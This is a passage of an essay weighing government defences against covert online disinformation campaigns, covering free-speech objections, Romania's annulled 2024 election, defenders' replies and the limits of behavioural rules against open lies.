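Critics of these defences can accept that covert campaigns exist and are dishonest, while still objecting that the power to fight them will fall to people with reasons to misuse it. Schroeder and colleagues themselves write that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information. Giving a government the power to police manipulation may therefore let one of the main manipulators define the offence.

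Targeting behaviour doesn't fully avoid the problem of who decides what is true. Unions, churches and political parties also coordinate their members' posts, and officials choosing which coordination to investigate will find their opponents' more suspicious. Anonymity also has honourable uses, as when Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for the American constitution under the shared pseudonym "Publius". Readers have rights too, and in 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad.

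Critics can add that the evidence of harm is weak. The best study of the Russian campaign in 2016 could not detect an effect on opinions or votes, so a government needs a strong reason to restrict speech to prevent another one. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), a British statutory committee that advises Ofcom, writes that overreaction to disinformation may be an even greater threat than disinformation itself, and that the measures needed to eliminate disinformation would end an open society. In late 2022 the government dropped plans to let Ofcom regulate "legal but harmful" content for adults, which many had expected to include disinformation.

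In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. The news site Snoop then reported that the tax authority had traced part of the promotion to a campaign paid for by the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The party denied intending to help Georgescu. The court had cancelled millions of votes based on intelligence that the public could not fully check, and at least some of the activity appears to have been domestic.

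Defenders of these measures reply that a rule against running a thousand fake accounts applies whatever the accounts say, and leaves the operator free to make the same argument as one person. They add that doing nothing is not neutral, because platforms already rank and remove posts by rules that few outsiders can inspect, and organised harassment drives people out of public debate. They also point out that audits and researcher access do not restrict any user's speech.

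These replies are convincing for audits, disclosure and the removal of accounts that demonstrably share one hidden owner. They are much weaker for emergency removal of posts or for government-run AI agents that argue with citizens, which Schroeder and colleagues call perhaps the most perilous of the measures they propose. Independent oversight and a right of appeal would reduce the danger, but a government that wanted to misuse these powers would have reason to weaken the oversight.

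Behavioural defences also do nothing about a politician who lies openly, because there is no hidden operator to expose. The main protection against such lies is the ordinary work of courts, reporters and election officials, which has limits too. Judges rejected about 60 lawsuits over the 2020 American election, but a large minority of Americans did not accept the result.
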